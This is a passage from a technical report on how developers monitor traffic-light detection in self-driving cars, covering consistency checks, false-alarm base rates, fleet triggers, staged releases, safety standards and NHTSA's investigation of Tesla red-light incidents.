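These methods work poorly for checking the state of a traffic light. Lidar can confirm that a signal housing hangs over the road, which helps when the detector misses a light, but it cannot show that a reported green is wrong because it does not measure colour. To catch that error, the car needs a second camera, another traffic light or a different source of information.

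Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the path matches the reasoning. Its best version, which also receives lane positions, flagged all seven unsafe paths that people had judged inconsistent with the text. But this check would miss a model that misreads a red light, writes that the light is green and drives on, because its path matches its reasoning.

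### Checks that only traffic lights allow

Traffic lights follow rules that cars and pedestrians don't, and software can use those rules to find errors. US patent 11704912, *Label-free performance evaluator for traffic light classifier system* (2023), lists several such checks:

- Lights that govern the same movement should show the same state. The software records the share of time in which its readings of them differ.
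- A US signal goes from green to amber to red and back to green. A direct change from green to red, red to amber or amber to green suggests a misreading.
- A steady state normally lasts at least three seconds, and a flash about a third of a second. Anything shorter suggests flicker in the readings.
- Two cameras with overlapping views, or two vehicles at the same junction, should read the same light in the same way.
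- Most signals never show certain combinations of lamps, and a map can list the exceptions.

The method in the patent also compares each single-frame reading with the smoothed state. A rising share of readings that differ from that state would reveal a decline in detection that smoothing otherwise hides, before the car makes a mistake at the stop line.

These checks rest on the assumption that serious errors are rare and usually come with smaller ones that are frequent enough to count. A detector is more likely to flicker between red and green on some approaches, or to misread one of two lights, before it reads a red light as green for a whole approach. This assumption is plausible for errors caused by blur or distance, but weaker for an unfamiliar lamp design, which a detector may misread consistently from the first encounter.

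The colour-sequence check can miss an error when the detector first reads a red light correctly, then misreads it as green until the car reaches the line. Red to green is a legal change, so the log looks the same as if the light had really changed. The check catches the error only if the reading returns to red while the light is still in view, which may be too late for the car. It therefore works better as a fleet statistic than as protection during the approach.

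It also produces false alarms. If a truck hides the light throughout its amber phase, the car records a change from green to red although every reading was right. If the car first detects an amber light one second before it turns red, it will record an amber that is too short. In Germany and Britain, amber lights up with red just before green, so software programmed with only the American sequence could flag a normal change.

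Agreement between lights has a more serious limit, which a short calculation shows. Suppose that two lights for the same movement are red and that the detector can read each only as red or green. Let e be the share of approaches on which it misreads a given light, the same for both, and b the share on which it misreads both. The readings disagree whenever exactly one is wrong:

rate of disagreement = 2 × (e − b)

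Suppose that e is 0.3 per cent and b is 0.1 per cent, so the readings disagree on 0.4 per cent of approaches. Haze on the lens then raises e to 0.5 per cent and b to 0.4 per cent, because low sun now affects both lights at once. The disagreement rate falls to 0.2 per cent. An engineer who watched only the disagreement rate would report that the detector had improved, even though the share of approaches with two false greens had quadrupled.

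A prior map helps reveal missed lights because it shows approximately how many the car should have detected. The software can log the share of mapped lights it reads at, say, 50 metres, and the distance at which it first reads each one. Some misses will be due to trucks blocking the view or lights the city has removed. Comparing cars at the same junction helps separate the causes. If only one car reads a light late, its camera is suspect, but if all of them do, the cause is more likely a branch, a new lamp or a software update. Software that discards mapped lights without detections, as the Toronto system does, would lose this evidence unless it logged them first.

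The method in the patent also uses the detected errors to relabel images and retrain the detector. This is risky when the only evidence is a disagreement, because the software still has to determine which reading is right. If it picks the wrong one, it trains the detector to repeat the mistake. The disagreement may instead come from a fault in the signal itself, as the patent mentions. A person should therefore review the disputed images before they enter the training set.

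### Unfamiliar input

Other monitors use out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an image resembles the training images. One method trains a network to compress and rebuild the training images, then raises an alarm when the network rebuilds a new image badly. Another measures the distance between a new image's features and those of the training images.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions that such work often mixes up. The first is whether the vehicle is within the conditions its designers intended, such as daylight and a mapped area. The second is whether the image is unlike the training data. The third, and the only one that concerns the error itself, is whether this particular model is likely to be wrong on this image.

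The distinction comes from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. With f(x) for the model's answer and Ω(x) for the correct one:

scope of f = all inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x)

A perfect monitor would accept every input within the detector's scope and reject every input outside it. Each new version of the detector has a different scope, even if the streets and training images stay the same. An operator who updates the detector therefore has to test the monitor again, and probably retrain it.

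Traffic lights offer examples of both mismatches between unfamiliarity and error. The TLD-READY detector did well on a drive in a season absent from its training images. A tiny arrow 120 metres away may be unreadable even if such arrows are familiar from training. Dario and colleagues accordingly describe unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best.

*TRIM* directly compares a measure of unfamiliarity with a monitor trained on actual errors, although for lidar. As the baseline, Yatbaz and colleagues measured how far each frame's features lay from those of the 50 nearest error-free training frames. This distance predicted missed objects with an AUROC of 0.617, while the trained monitor reached 0.704 on the same test frames. Unfamiliarity therefore contained some information about errors, but less than the monitor learned from examples of them.

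Traffic lights are especially hard to monitor because they appear so small in the image. A housing four pixels wide and ten high covers 40 pixels of a two-megapixel image, or 0.002 per cent. A score for the whole image will be far more sensitive to snow or an unusual building than to a new arrow. The monitor would have to examine the area around each light separately, and it can do that for a light the detector missed only if a map shows where to look.

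*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, criticises researchers who treat a monitor's accuracy at recognising unfamiliar inputs as a measure of safety. An alternative is to predict the dangerous event itself. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) predicts future paths and checks them for collisions, with a margin that adapts to recent prediction errors. The method worked in two case studies with racing cars. Running a red light is harder to predict this way, because whether a path breaks the rule depends on the signal state, which the detector may have got wrong.

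### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a detector seriously misreads a light on one approach in 10,000, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of these failures while raising a false alarm on only 1 per cent of the other approaches. This monitor would be far better than the published ones above. The table shows the results over a million approaches, first at this failure rate and then with serious misreadings twice as frequent.

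| | One failure in 10,000 | Two failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 200 |
| Failures detected | 95 | 190 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,998 |
| All alarms | 10,094 | 10,188 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 0.9% | 1.9% |

More than 99 per cent of the alarms are false at first, simply because good approaches outnumber bad ones so heavily. In general, with failure rate q, detection rate r and false-alarm rate f:

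share of alarms that are right = q × r / (q × r + (1 − q) × f)

The *TRIM* monitor had a false-alarm rate of 75.9 per cent when it detected 95 per cent of misses. At that rate, only about one alarm in 8,000 would be right, which is hardly better than picking approaches at random. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

The last column matters most for silent degradation because the failure rate has doubled, but the number of alarms has risen by less than 1 per cent. Random variation alone would change a count of this size by about 100 from one period to the next, and a week of fog could easily have a larger effect than the doubled failure rate. An engineer who tracks the total would therefore not notice the increase.

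These figures are per approach. If the monitor classified every frame separately, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and independent errors, an approach of 173 frames would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces that chance but delays the warning.

A monitor with so many false alarms can still be useful if the response to an alarm causes little disruption. Under the earlier example's assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, the car should go only when it is more than 99.9 per cent sure of green. After an alarm in the first column, the chance that the reading is right is about 99.1 per cent, so the car should slow down and prepare to stop. It would brake needlessly on one approach in a hundred. That may be acceptable for gentle early braking, but not for emergency stops. Warning a human driver would be a poor choice, because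 a driver who gets a hundred false warnings for each real one will probably stop paying attention.

The other good use of a monitor is to choose which images people should label. Without it, they would have to check a million approaches to find the 100 failures, but with it they could find 95 of them by checking about 10,000. Those labels would also reveal the doubling, since confirmed failures would rise from 95 to 190. For the figures assumed here, I would put more weight on this use than on the alarm in the car, since the people labeling images have time to discard false alarms.

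### When the monitor fails with the detector

The 95 per cent in this example is based on the assumption that the monitor does equally well on every kind of failure. If half of the detector's failures instead have a cause that also defeats the monitor, then out of 100 failures the monitor misses those 50 and 5 per cent of the rest, so it detects about 47. A test whose images did not include the shared cause would still give a figure of 95 per cent.

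A monitor that uses the detector's camera is vulnerable to such causes because it cannot recover what the camera failed to record. If glare turns a red lamp and a green lamp into the same white patch, any program that receives only the image must give the same output for both, so it cannot flag the dangerous case without also flagging the harmless one. Tesla's degradation detection, covered below, has to deal with poor camera visibility in cars on the road.

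A monitor can be useful even if it shares the detector's camera. Dirt and haze change large parts of the image, so the monitor can often recognise them even when the detector can no longer read the light. Faults that leave the image looking normal are harder to detect. For example, a camera knocked one degree out of alignment still takes sharp images, and an LED lamp captured in its off phase looks switched off.

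A monitor that uses the detector's internal features depends on the detector's network as well as its camera. If the network converts an unfamiliar red arrow into nearly the same features as a green one, the monitor receives those misleading features too. Training both programs on the same images gives them the same gaps, and running them on the same computer means an overload can delay both the detector's output and the monitor's warning.

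The patent suggests a second vehicle as a source of comparison, but its detections would be only partly independent. Two cars side by side face the same sun, and cars in the same fleet probably run the same detector. A roadside camera facing another way, or a radio message from the signal controller, would share fewer causes of failure with the car's detector, but few junctions have the equipment.

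Developers can test for shared failures by deliberately causing them. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) models camera and lidar faults, injects them into a driving system and searches for the ones that lead to unsafe driving. To test a traffic-light monitor this way, developers would have to inject the same fault into the detector's and the monitor's inputs at the same time. Reporting the share of the detector's failures that the monitor catches under each fault would be more useful than an average over all faults, which could hide a fault that disables both.

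## Developers' documents: how a fleet is watched after release

A developer can inject faults into a test vehicle before release, but afterwards it must find the faults that streets, weather and ageing equipment have produced, in a fleet that drives far more than people can review. Most public descriptions of this work come from the companies themselves. Technical standards also set requirements, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

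According to CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025), a third party audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme and its safety case, the company's formal argument, with evidence, that its cars are safe enough for public roads. Auditing these is different from measuring how often the cars misread a traffic light.

The usual cycle starts when software picks out short clips in which something may have gone wrong. People or programs label the clips, and confirmed errors go into a regression set, a collection of test cases for later versions. Engineers retrain the model, test it on that set, and release it to a growing share of the fleet.

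### Triggers

A trigger is a rule or program that selects a clip. *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data* (Karpathy, 2025), a Tesla patent, describes one design. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples of something the car's network handles badly, such as a tunnel exit. They train a small classifier to recognise it from the network's internal features, and send the classifier to the fleet without changing the driving software. Each car scores its own images. If the score passes a threshold and other conditions hold, such as the driver having recently switched off the automation, the car uploads the images with its location, speed and braking. People annotate the images and engineers retrain the network. The patent does not prove that cars use the design in this form.

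The same design could collect images of a new kind of arrow light, but only if somebody already knew about the arrow. The classifier also depends on the network's own features, so it shares the weakness of the feature-based monitors described earlier.

Developers may limit each car to one clip every 30 minutes to reduce uploads. A car with a hazy lens that misreads ten lights in half an hour would then send one clip, the same as a car that misreads one light. The number of clips hardly rises as the camera gets worse, so it is a poor measure of the error rate.

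Waymo's monitoring, which is described here entirely from the company's own reports, includes a trigger based on driving behaviour. According to *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a program called the Critic searches driving logs for poor driving. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic looks for breaches of traffic law as well as uncomfortable braking, and that feedback from riders and communities points to further cases. The company's Field Safety Program also collects concerns from employees and the public, according to *Sharing our safety framework* (2020).

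Waymo argues that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework". Some of that risk remains, because the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all use the same underlying model. If that model mistakes a certain red arrow for a green one, the Critic may classify driving through it as lawful. A rider who is looking at the light could notice the error.

Each kind of trigger has its own blind spot:

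| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes or takes over | A false green that the driver notices | An error that the driver also overlooks |
| Hard braking | A very late reading of red | A late reading that slightly firmer braking makes up for |
| Low confidence | A blurred or distant light | A confident false green |
| Flickering or conflicting readings | An unstable reading | The same wrong reading throughout the approach |
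| No detection where the map shows a light | A missed light | A light that is not on the map |
| Complaint from a rider or bystander | A car that visibly runs a red light | An error with no visible effect |

The most serious gap in monitoring is a light that goes undetected, because the software then produces no output that could set off a trigger. If there is no cross traffic, the drive also looks normal. Developers can catch many of these misses with a map. Without one, the developer has to save some clips regardless of what the detector reported, either at random or at places where other cars have detected a light. Reviewers have to go through many random clips to find a failure, because failures are so rare.

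Comparing two separate sources of clips can help estimate how many failures both miss. Suppose triggers find 60 confirmed failures in a month, complaints lead to 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The triggers caught 12 of the 20 failures behind the complaints, or 60 per cent. If they caught the same share of all failures, there were about 100, of which 32 appear on neither list. This estimate is probably too low, because both sources tend to miss less noticeable errors.

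### Labels that arrive late

Nobody labels a traffic light while the car is approaching it, but the correct label often becomes available seconds later, when the light is large in the image. Tesla's *Generating ground truth for machine learning from time series elements*, another patent, describes using later images to label earlier ones, mainly for lane lines. Over, say, 30 seconds, the car gets a close view of each part of the line. A program combines the best views and uses the result to label the first image, in which most of the line was far away or hidden. The patent also mentions traffic control signs as a possible use.

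Traffic lights are harder because they change. A car at 50 km/h takes 5.8 seconds to get from 100 metres to 20 metres away, and a red light may turn green in that time. The software can therefore use the colour it reads up close to label earlier images only as far back as the last change. The housing doesn't move, so the software can use the close view to label its position for the whole approach and work out how far away the car first detected the light.

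If the car still misreads the light at close range, the label based on those later frames is also wrong. If the car correctly reads a light as red from a distance but misreads it as green up close, a program that treats the closest frames as correct may record that the light changed, or count the earlier, correct reading as the error.

Offline labelling can help because it runs after the drive, so it has no deadline and can use a larger model. Motional's *Technically Speaking Offline Perception* describes a system that the driverless-car company uses to label its logged data automatically instead of by hand. Offline labelling also fails when glare hides the light's colour from the camera.

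Other cars can also supply labels. Patsnap's *Patent drafting analysis of Tesla's labeling training data* quotes a claim in which images from several vehicles produce a three-dimensional model of a place, which then labels images from another vehicle. This works for fixed objects, so the model can reveal a missed light by showing that a signal housing hangs over the junction, but it cannot supply the light's colour at a given moment. Checking the colour requires two cars facing the same signal at the same time, and even then both may make the same error.

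Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of its owner's manual, says that the feature works best on roads that Teslas drive frequently. Errors may therefore be more common on roads they rarely drive, where the fleet also collects the least data for detecting those errors.

At the few junctions that broadcast their signal timing, software could compare each logged reading with the broadcast state for the car's lane. This would also measure latency, since the broadcast gives the time of each change. But if the junction's clock and the car's clock differ by half a second, every change will look like half a second of wrong readings. The broadcast reports the state the controller commanded, so it won't show that a lamp has burnt out.

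### Regression sets

A confirmed error can become a permanent test case. For a traffic light, the case would contain the images, the correct state for the car's lane, and the distance by which the software must have read it. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) proposes that engineers use monitoring after deployment to write new test scenarios and set their pass-or-fail criteria.

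The total score on such a set can mislead. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 970. The gain of 20 may consist of 45 repaired cases and 25 regressions, and if most of the 25 involve red arrows, the update has made the car more dangerous at those lights. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case. (Tesla has an internal metric called "regressions", which comes up in the defect investigation below.)

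A clip also stops being a fair test once engineers have used it for training. Test cases should come from approaches, and preferably junctions, that are not in the training set. Holding back some frames of an approach used for training is not enough, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Even a well-kept test set contains only the failures that somebody found. Its images may come from an older camera or from cleaner lenses than the fleet has now, so a detector can pass every case while its performance on the road declines.

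Replaying a recorded clip can test whether the car reads a traffic light correctly, but not how it drives, because the recorded traffic cannot react to the car. Waymo considers such replays insufficient and uses simulations in which other road users respond. It says it tests each fix in these simulations and that the Critic verifies the result before the safety review. The simulations are useful for testing how the car brakes, but they provide weaker evidence about whether it can read an unfamiliar lamp, because the shared model behind the simulator may not reproduce the lamp correctly.

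### Shadow running

In shadow running, a new model processes live images in cars on the road, but the car only logs its outputs while a person or the current software keeps control. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars tested its technology this way during normal driving, according to Automotive Testing Technology International.

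Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2019 2Q* (2019), written for shareholders, describes a feature for stopping at traffic lights and stop signs that was running in shadow mode. The company compared the software's output with what drivers did in tens of millions of cases.

A driver's behaviour is an imperfect label for the light's colour. Drivers stop at green lights when a queue or a pedestrian is in the way, and they sometimes drive through amber or turn right on red. If the shadow model reads a red light as green while the driver stops behind a queue, an engineer may blame the disagreement on the queue and overlook the false green. The label is clearest when the driver is first in the queue and stops at the stop line, or when the driver goes straight on without slowing.

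The other option is to compare the new model with the one controlling the vehicle. Suppose that over a million approaches the old model fails on 100 and the new one on 80, including 60 where both fail. The models then disagree on the 40 approaches where only the old one fails and the 20 where only the new one does. People who review these disagreements will correctly conclude that the new model is better, but they will miss the 60 shared failures, which are three-quarters of the new model's errors.

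Shadow running also takes up computing time, so an engineer who adds a shadow model should watch the live detector's tail latency.

### Staged release

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how their employer, Waymo, approves and releases new software. Waymo releases each new version in phases, across the fleet and from place to place, following a plan it sets in advance. It monitors the cars more closely at the start to check whether they perform as predicted. It can also cap the fleet's mileage and divide it among cities, for instance because one gets heavier rain than another. If monitoring reveals a new risk, Waymo can suspend part or all of the service. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked releases or restricted running services.

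Their account also leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider cannot tell how large a decline would stop a release.

*FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)*, an article on the enthusiast site Tesla Oracle, reports that a new version of Tesla's driving software had reached about 1 per cent of the North American fleet after eight days. The percentage comes from third-party tracking services. One owner posted a video of an apparent regression on a left turn across traffic, but a single video cannot show how common the problem was.

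Early recipients of Tesla's updates have included people who publish review videos. They find problems quickly, but they are not a random sample of drivers. If Tesla instead chose the first cars at random within each city, it could compare them with cars running the old version in the same weeks. Weather and road works would then affect both groups alike.

Suppose 1,000 cars get a new version and each makes 20 signal approaches a day. At one failure per 10,000 approaches, the group has about 14 failures a week. If the update doubles the rate, it has about 28, a clear difference if somebody finds and confirms the failures. But the group drives only in that week's conditions, so a version released in June may be running in every car before any of them drives into a low winter sun.

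### What the standards require

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that three international standards for road vehicles each cover part of the subject. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 applies to systems with complex sensors and covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as is usually the case when a detector reads a red arrow as green. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components.

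ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to keep watching for such weaknesses once vehicles are in operation. Its acceptance criteria can be quantitative or qualitative, as Favarò and colleagues point out, so a company need not express them all as error rates. Under ISO/PAS 8800, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), weaknesses found in operation should feed into the AI system's safety requirements. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), which proposes a runtime monitor, also refers to clauses on operational monitoring, risk control and human oversight.

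ISO/PAS 8800 does not set the permitted number of false greens. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the standard for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for each AI component, and argues that nobody has done this for level 3 systems. A developer can therefore follow the process carefully and still choose a lenient limit on false greens.

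UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, goes further on measurement. It first appeared in 2020, and the current edition is UL (2023). It sets out what a company's safety case must address and how good the argument must be. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* stresses that the standard is not a test the vehicle has to pass.

ANSI/UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes as a link between the safety case and data from running vehicles. Safe Autonomy's *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured value with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to revise its argument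 or its system.

A miss rate of 1 per cent on one camera becomes an indicator only when the developer has worked out a threshold for that vehicle, because other sensors may make up for the misses. An indicator can be leading, such as missed detections on one camera, or lagging, such as collisions. Some indicators make sense only for a fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may fall within that allowance or be part of a worrying trend, and the developer can tell which only from the fleet's total distance and history.

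Edge Case Research (2020), a company involved in the standard, lists three questions for such indicators: whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. The last two matter most for silent degradation, because checking them can give a warning before the car does anything dangerous. Developers still choose the metrics and thresholds. In the EU, a regulation also requires in-service monitoring and reporting for automated driving systems (*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, 2024).

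### A sample indicator for false greens

Compliance with the rules of the road is one of Waymo's twelve criteria for approving a release. Favarò and colleagues give success rates per encounter, estimated from field monitoring or simulation, as an example of how the company measures it. For traffic lights, an encounter would be one approach to a signal. The following indicator uses that unit, with illustrative values that come from no company or standard.

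| Part | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Claim in the safety case | In low sun, fewer than one in 10,000 approaches to a light that is not green produce a false green |
| Metric | Approaches on which the planner receives green for the car's lane for at least half a second in the last 60 metres, although the light is not green |
| Slice | Sun less than 15 degrees above the horizon and within 20 degrees of the light, separately for each software version and camera type |
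| Sample | Random approaches to mapped lights, whatever the detector reported, with labels from people |
| Threshold | No false green in 30,000 approaches |
| Response to a false green | Halt the rollout, search for the same error in other cars, make cars slow down in low sun unless a second light agrees, and add the clip to the regression set |

The threshold follows from the 3/n rule given earlier for road tests. To pass nine times out of ten, a detector could fail no more than about once in 300,000 approaches.

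If one approach in 200 falls into the slice, collecting 30,000 such approaches requires six million in all. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each pass 50 lights a day would need 40 days. At 20 seconds per clip, reviewers would need about 167 hours to check the 30,000 clips. For the worst glare, they would also need later frames or a second camera.

If the developer replaces its software every month, no version stays on the road long enough to pass on this indicator. The developer therefore also needs a faster indicator, such as the distance at which cars can first read a traffic light reliably in low sun. Every approach to a light gives a measurement, so a decline can show within days.

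To detect a problem that occurs only in certain conditions, a developer must be able to split its data by those conditions. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval of its level 2 system FSD (Supervised), covers nearly two billion miles of driving with the system in 2025. Tesla states that it cannot directly split its fleet-wide data by every relevant condition, and that the fleet-wide studies do not control for weather, time of day or lighting. The studies do separate types of road, but a problem in low sun could go unnoticed in those figures.

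The dashboard also includes more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, with results by weather and time of day. Each test is an encounter with a known feature, such as a traffic light or a roundabout. Tesla reports that the system passed over 99 per cent of them, including 99.2 per cent of those at intersections, and that no test produced a safety-critical event. If all the tests were independent, the rate of such events would probably be below one in 77,000 tests. But the cars met the same features repeatedly, and only some of those features were traffic lights, so the upper limit on the rate for misread lights is higher. The figures are self-reported and cover chosen routes rather than the fleet's everyday driving.

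A developer could separate out the approaches to traffic lights made in low sun without adding a sensor. The date, the time and the car's location give the sun's position, and the car's heading shows whether it is driving towards the sun. The developer could add this to the record of every approach, but would still need a weather record or the image itself to tell whether the sun was behind a cloud.

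## Field records: vehicles that drove through red lights

When a car runs a red light on a public road, its developer may have detailed logs, but outsiders usually have only a complaint, a crash report or a video. These sources often show that the car entered the intersection on red, but they seldom show whether it misread the light or read it correctly and drove on.

### Tesla's red-light reports

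On 7 October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened investigation PE25012 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system. The investigation covers an estimated 2.9 million cars.

The opening document, NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), counts 58 reports: 44 complaints to the agency and 14 crash or media reports. The reports also cover Teslas entering oncoming lanes or going straight from turn-only lanes, so 58 is not the number of red lights that Teslas ran.

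The reports about red lights consist of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports that Tesla filed under the Standing General Order. In each of the six crashes, a Tesla with FSD switched on entered a junction on red and collided with other vehicles. Four of these crashes caused injuries.

The complaints and the media report allege that the car set off again before the light changed, that it did not stop fully, or that it failed to detect and display the correct signal state. Only the last allegation is directly about misreading the light. The driver's screen doesn't settle whether the car misread the light either. If the screen showed red as the car drove off, the software had detected a red light but may have followed a green light for another lane.

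According to NHTSA, at least some of the crashes appeared to happen after the car had come to a complete stop. A loss of detection range is an unlikely cause of these crashes, because it would make a car brake late rather than set off from a stop. The software may have misread the red light at close range, mistaken another lane's green light for the car's own, or lost a light that was too high for the camera. It may also have detected the red light correctly and moved the car anyway. The stop does not prove that the software ever detected the red light, because the car could have stopped for a queue.

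Whether the car had stopped also affects the driver's chance of preventing a crash. If a stationary car accelerates into the junction at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes hard, at 7 m/s², after 1.5 seconds, the car stops about 3 metres from where it started, probably before it reaches the cross traffic.

A car that approaches a red light at 50 km/h and fails to brake gives its driver little time to intervene. A comfortable stop has to begin 32 metres before the line and an emergency stop 14 metres before it, and the car travels between those points in 1.3 seconds. A driver who waits until the first point to see whether the car will brake, and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, crosses the line at about 21 km/h. Even an attentive driver can therefore fail to prevent the violation. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened in time.

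### Repeated incidents in Joppa

Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police before opening the investigation, and concluded that the problem there might be repeatable.

If random errors caused 25 incidents across 10,000 equally busy junctions, the chance that any two would happen at the same junction would be about 3 per cent. Some clustering is likely in practice, because some junctions are busier than others and police who investigate one crash may look for others nearby. Even so, several failures at one junction suggest a local cause, such as an unusual arrangement of lights, a wrong map entry or a light that is hard to see from one lane.

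A repeatable failure is useful to engineers because they can send a car down the same approach with different software versions and at different times of day, and log the detector's output. They could also find out whether the software had always failed there or began failing after an update or a change to the signals. Outsiders can't tell which, because NHTSA's opening document does not give the dates of the Joppa incidents.

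NHTSA says it understands that Tesla has since taken action to address the problem at this junction, but does not describe the action. Tesla might have corrected its map, retrained the network on images from the junction or added a special rule for it. A correction that applies only to Joppa would end the incidents there but leave the same weakness at similar junctions. It would also make the fault harder for investigators to reproduce.

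### The logs that separate misreading from bad decisions

In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, 80 in all. News of the investigation may have prompted drivers to report older incidents, so the increase from 58 two months earlier does not prove that FSD had become worse.

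For every crash, NHTSA requested a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It asked for the timeline to include how the system classified the traffic lights, whether the classification was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the system planned to do. NHTSA also requested the indications shown to the driver, any faults in the system, and the driver's use of the steering, brake and accelerator.

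The table shows how an investigator could use these records for a car that entered on red.

| What the software read for the car's lane | What happened next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Red, in good time | The software planned to go | Wrong decision |
| Red, but only near the line | The car braked too late | Late detection or slow processing |
| Green, from the car's own light | The software planned to go | False green |
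| Green, from another lane's light | The software planned to go | Wrong relevance |
| No light | The software planned to go | Missed red |
| Red | The software planned to stop, but the driver pressed the accelerator | Driver's action |

An investigator needs the camera images or the signal's timing records to establish that the light was red. The developer's reading of its logs is not enough, because the software that misread a light will also have logged the wrong colour. NHTSA requested the related videos, vehicle logs and recordings of the car's central screen for all the reports, including those without a crash.

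The agency also asked for the map and software versions in use during each incident. If all the Joppa incidents happened with one version of the map and stopped when Tesla replaced it, the map would be the most likely cause. If they began with a new version of FSD while the map stayed the same, a software regression would be more likely.

Two further requests bear on whether the system got worse. NHTSA asked for the miles driven with FSD engaged in each month up to November 2025, and for a list of every relevant change to the system, with its date and any reduction in incidents that followed. With the mileage figures, the agency could calculate incidents per mile by month. This rate would still be rough, because it would depend on how many drivers reported incidents, and because a mile of motorway has far fewer traffic lights than a mile of city street.

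Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer and could ask for more time. It could also request confidential treatment for its business information, so the most useful logs may never become public.

Electrek reported in March 2026 that the red-light investigation, PE25012, was still running and that NHTSA had just upgraded a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility to an engineering analysis, EA26002. In October 2026, UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned the red-light investigation but reported no upgrade, recall or closure. The red-light investigation therefore appears to be still open, with no published finding on whether the cars misread the lights or disobeyed them.

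### A dim light in Dallas and dark ones in San Francisco

Waymo has given a partial explanation for one case involving a driverless taxi. In May 2026, a driver's dash camera recorded the car entering a junction on Irving Boulevard in Dallas against a red light. According to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, the car drove through moving traffic, other drivers avoided it, and nobody reported an injury. The witness said the car kept edging forward as if about to turn, then drove out into the traffic.

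Waymo told FOX 4 that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane, and that it was taking steps to address the issue. This suggests a perception problem, but the company did not say what the software had detected. It may have missed the light, or classified it as switched off or green. The explanation is Waymo's own, and the company published no camera images with it.

The car may have edged forward because it classified the light as switched off, though neither the video nor the statement confirms this. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is reasonable in a power cut because the cross traffic has no green light either. At a junction where only one lamp is dim, the cross traffic still has a green light and will not expect to give way.

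If that is right, the car needs a way to tell a faulty or hard-to-see signal from a power cut. A power cut usually darkens every signal at a junction, so a single unlit signal next to lit ones is more likely to be faulty or hard to see. Steady cross traffic is another clue that the junction still has power. In either case, the car should treat the unlit signal as red until it has better evidence.

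Whether the Dallas case involved a decline depends on why the light looked dim. The detector may have begun to miss the light because the lamp had faded, or the light may always have looked dim from that lane, which would make it a constant weakness. Waymo had launched its Dallas service only in February, so it had at most a few months of passenger trips to compare. It could check its logs of earlier approaches from the same lane to see whether its cars had once detected the light from further away.

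In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, by contrast, the signals really were dark. The cars that waited for confirmation had apparently detected this, so the delay was in deciding how to respond.

The waiting caused some harm. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a news aggregator article, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand and that one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes. A developer who responds to what happened in Dallas by making cars more cautious at unlit signals could make the next power cut worse, unless the cars can tell the two situations apart.

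### An officer hidden from view

In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls on the same day, one for vehicles driving into closed freeway lanes and the other for their behaviour at junctions where people direct traffic. Both appear to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

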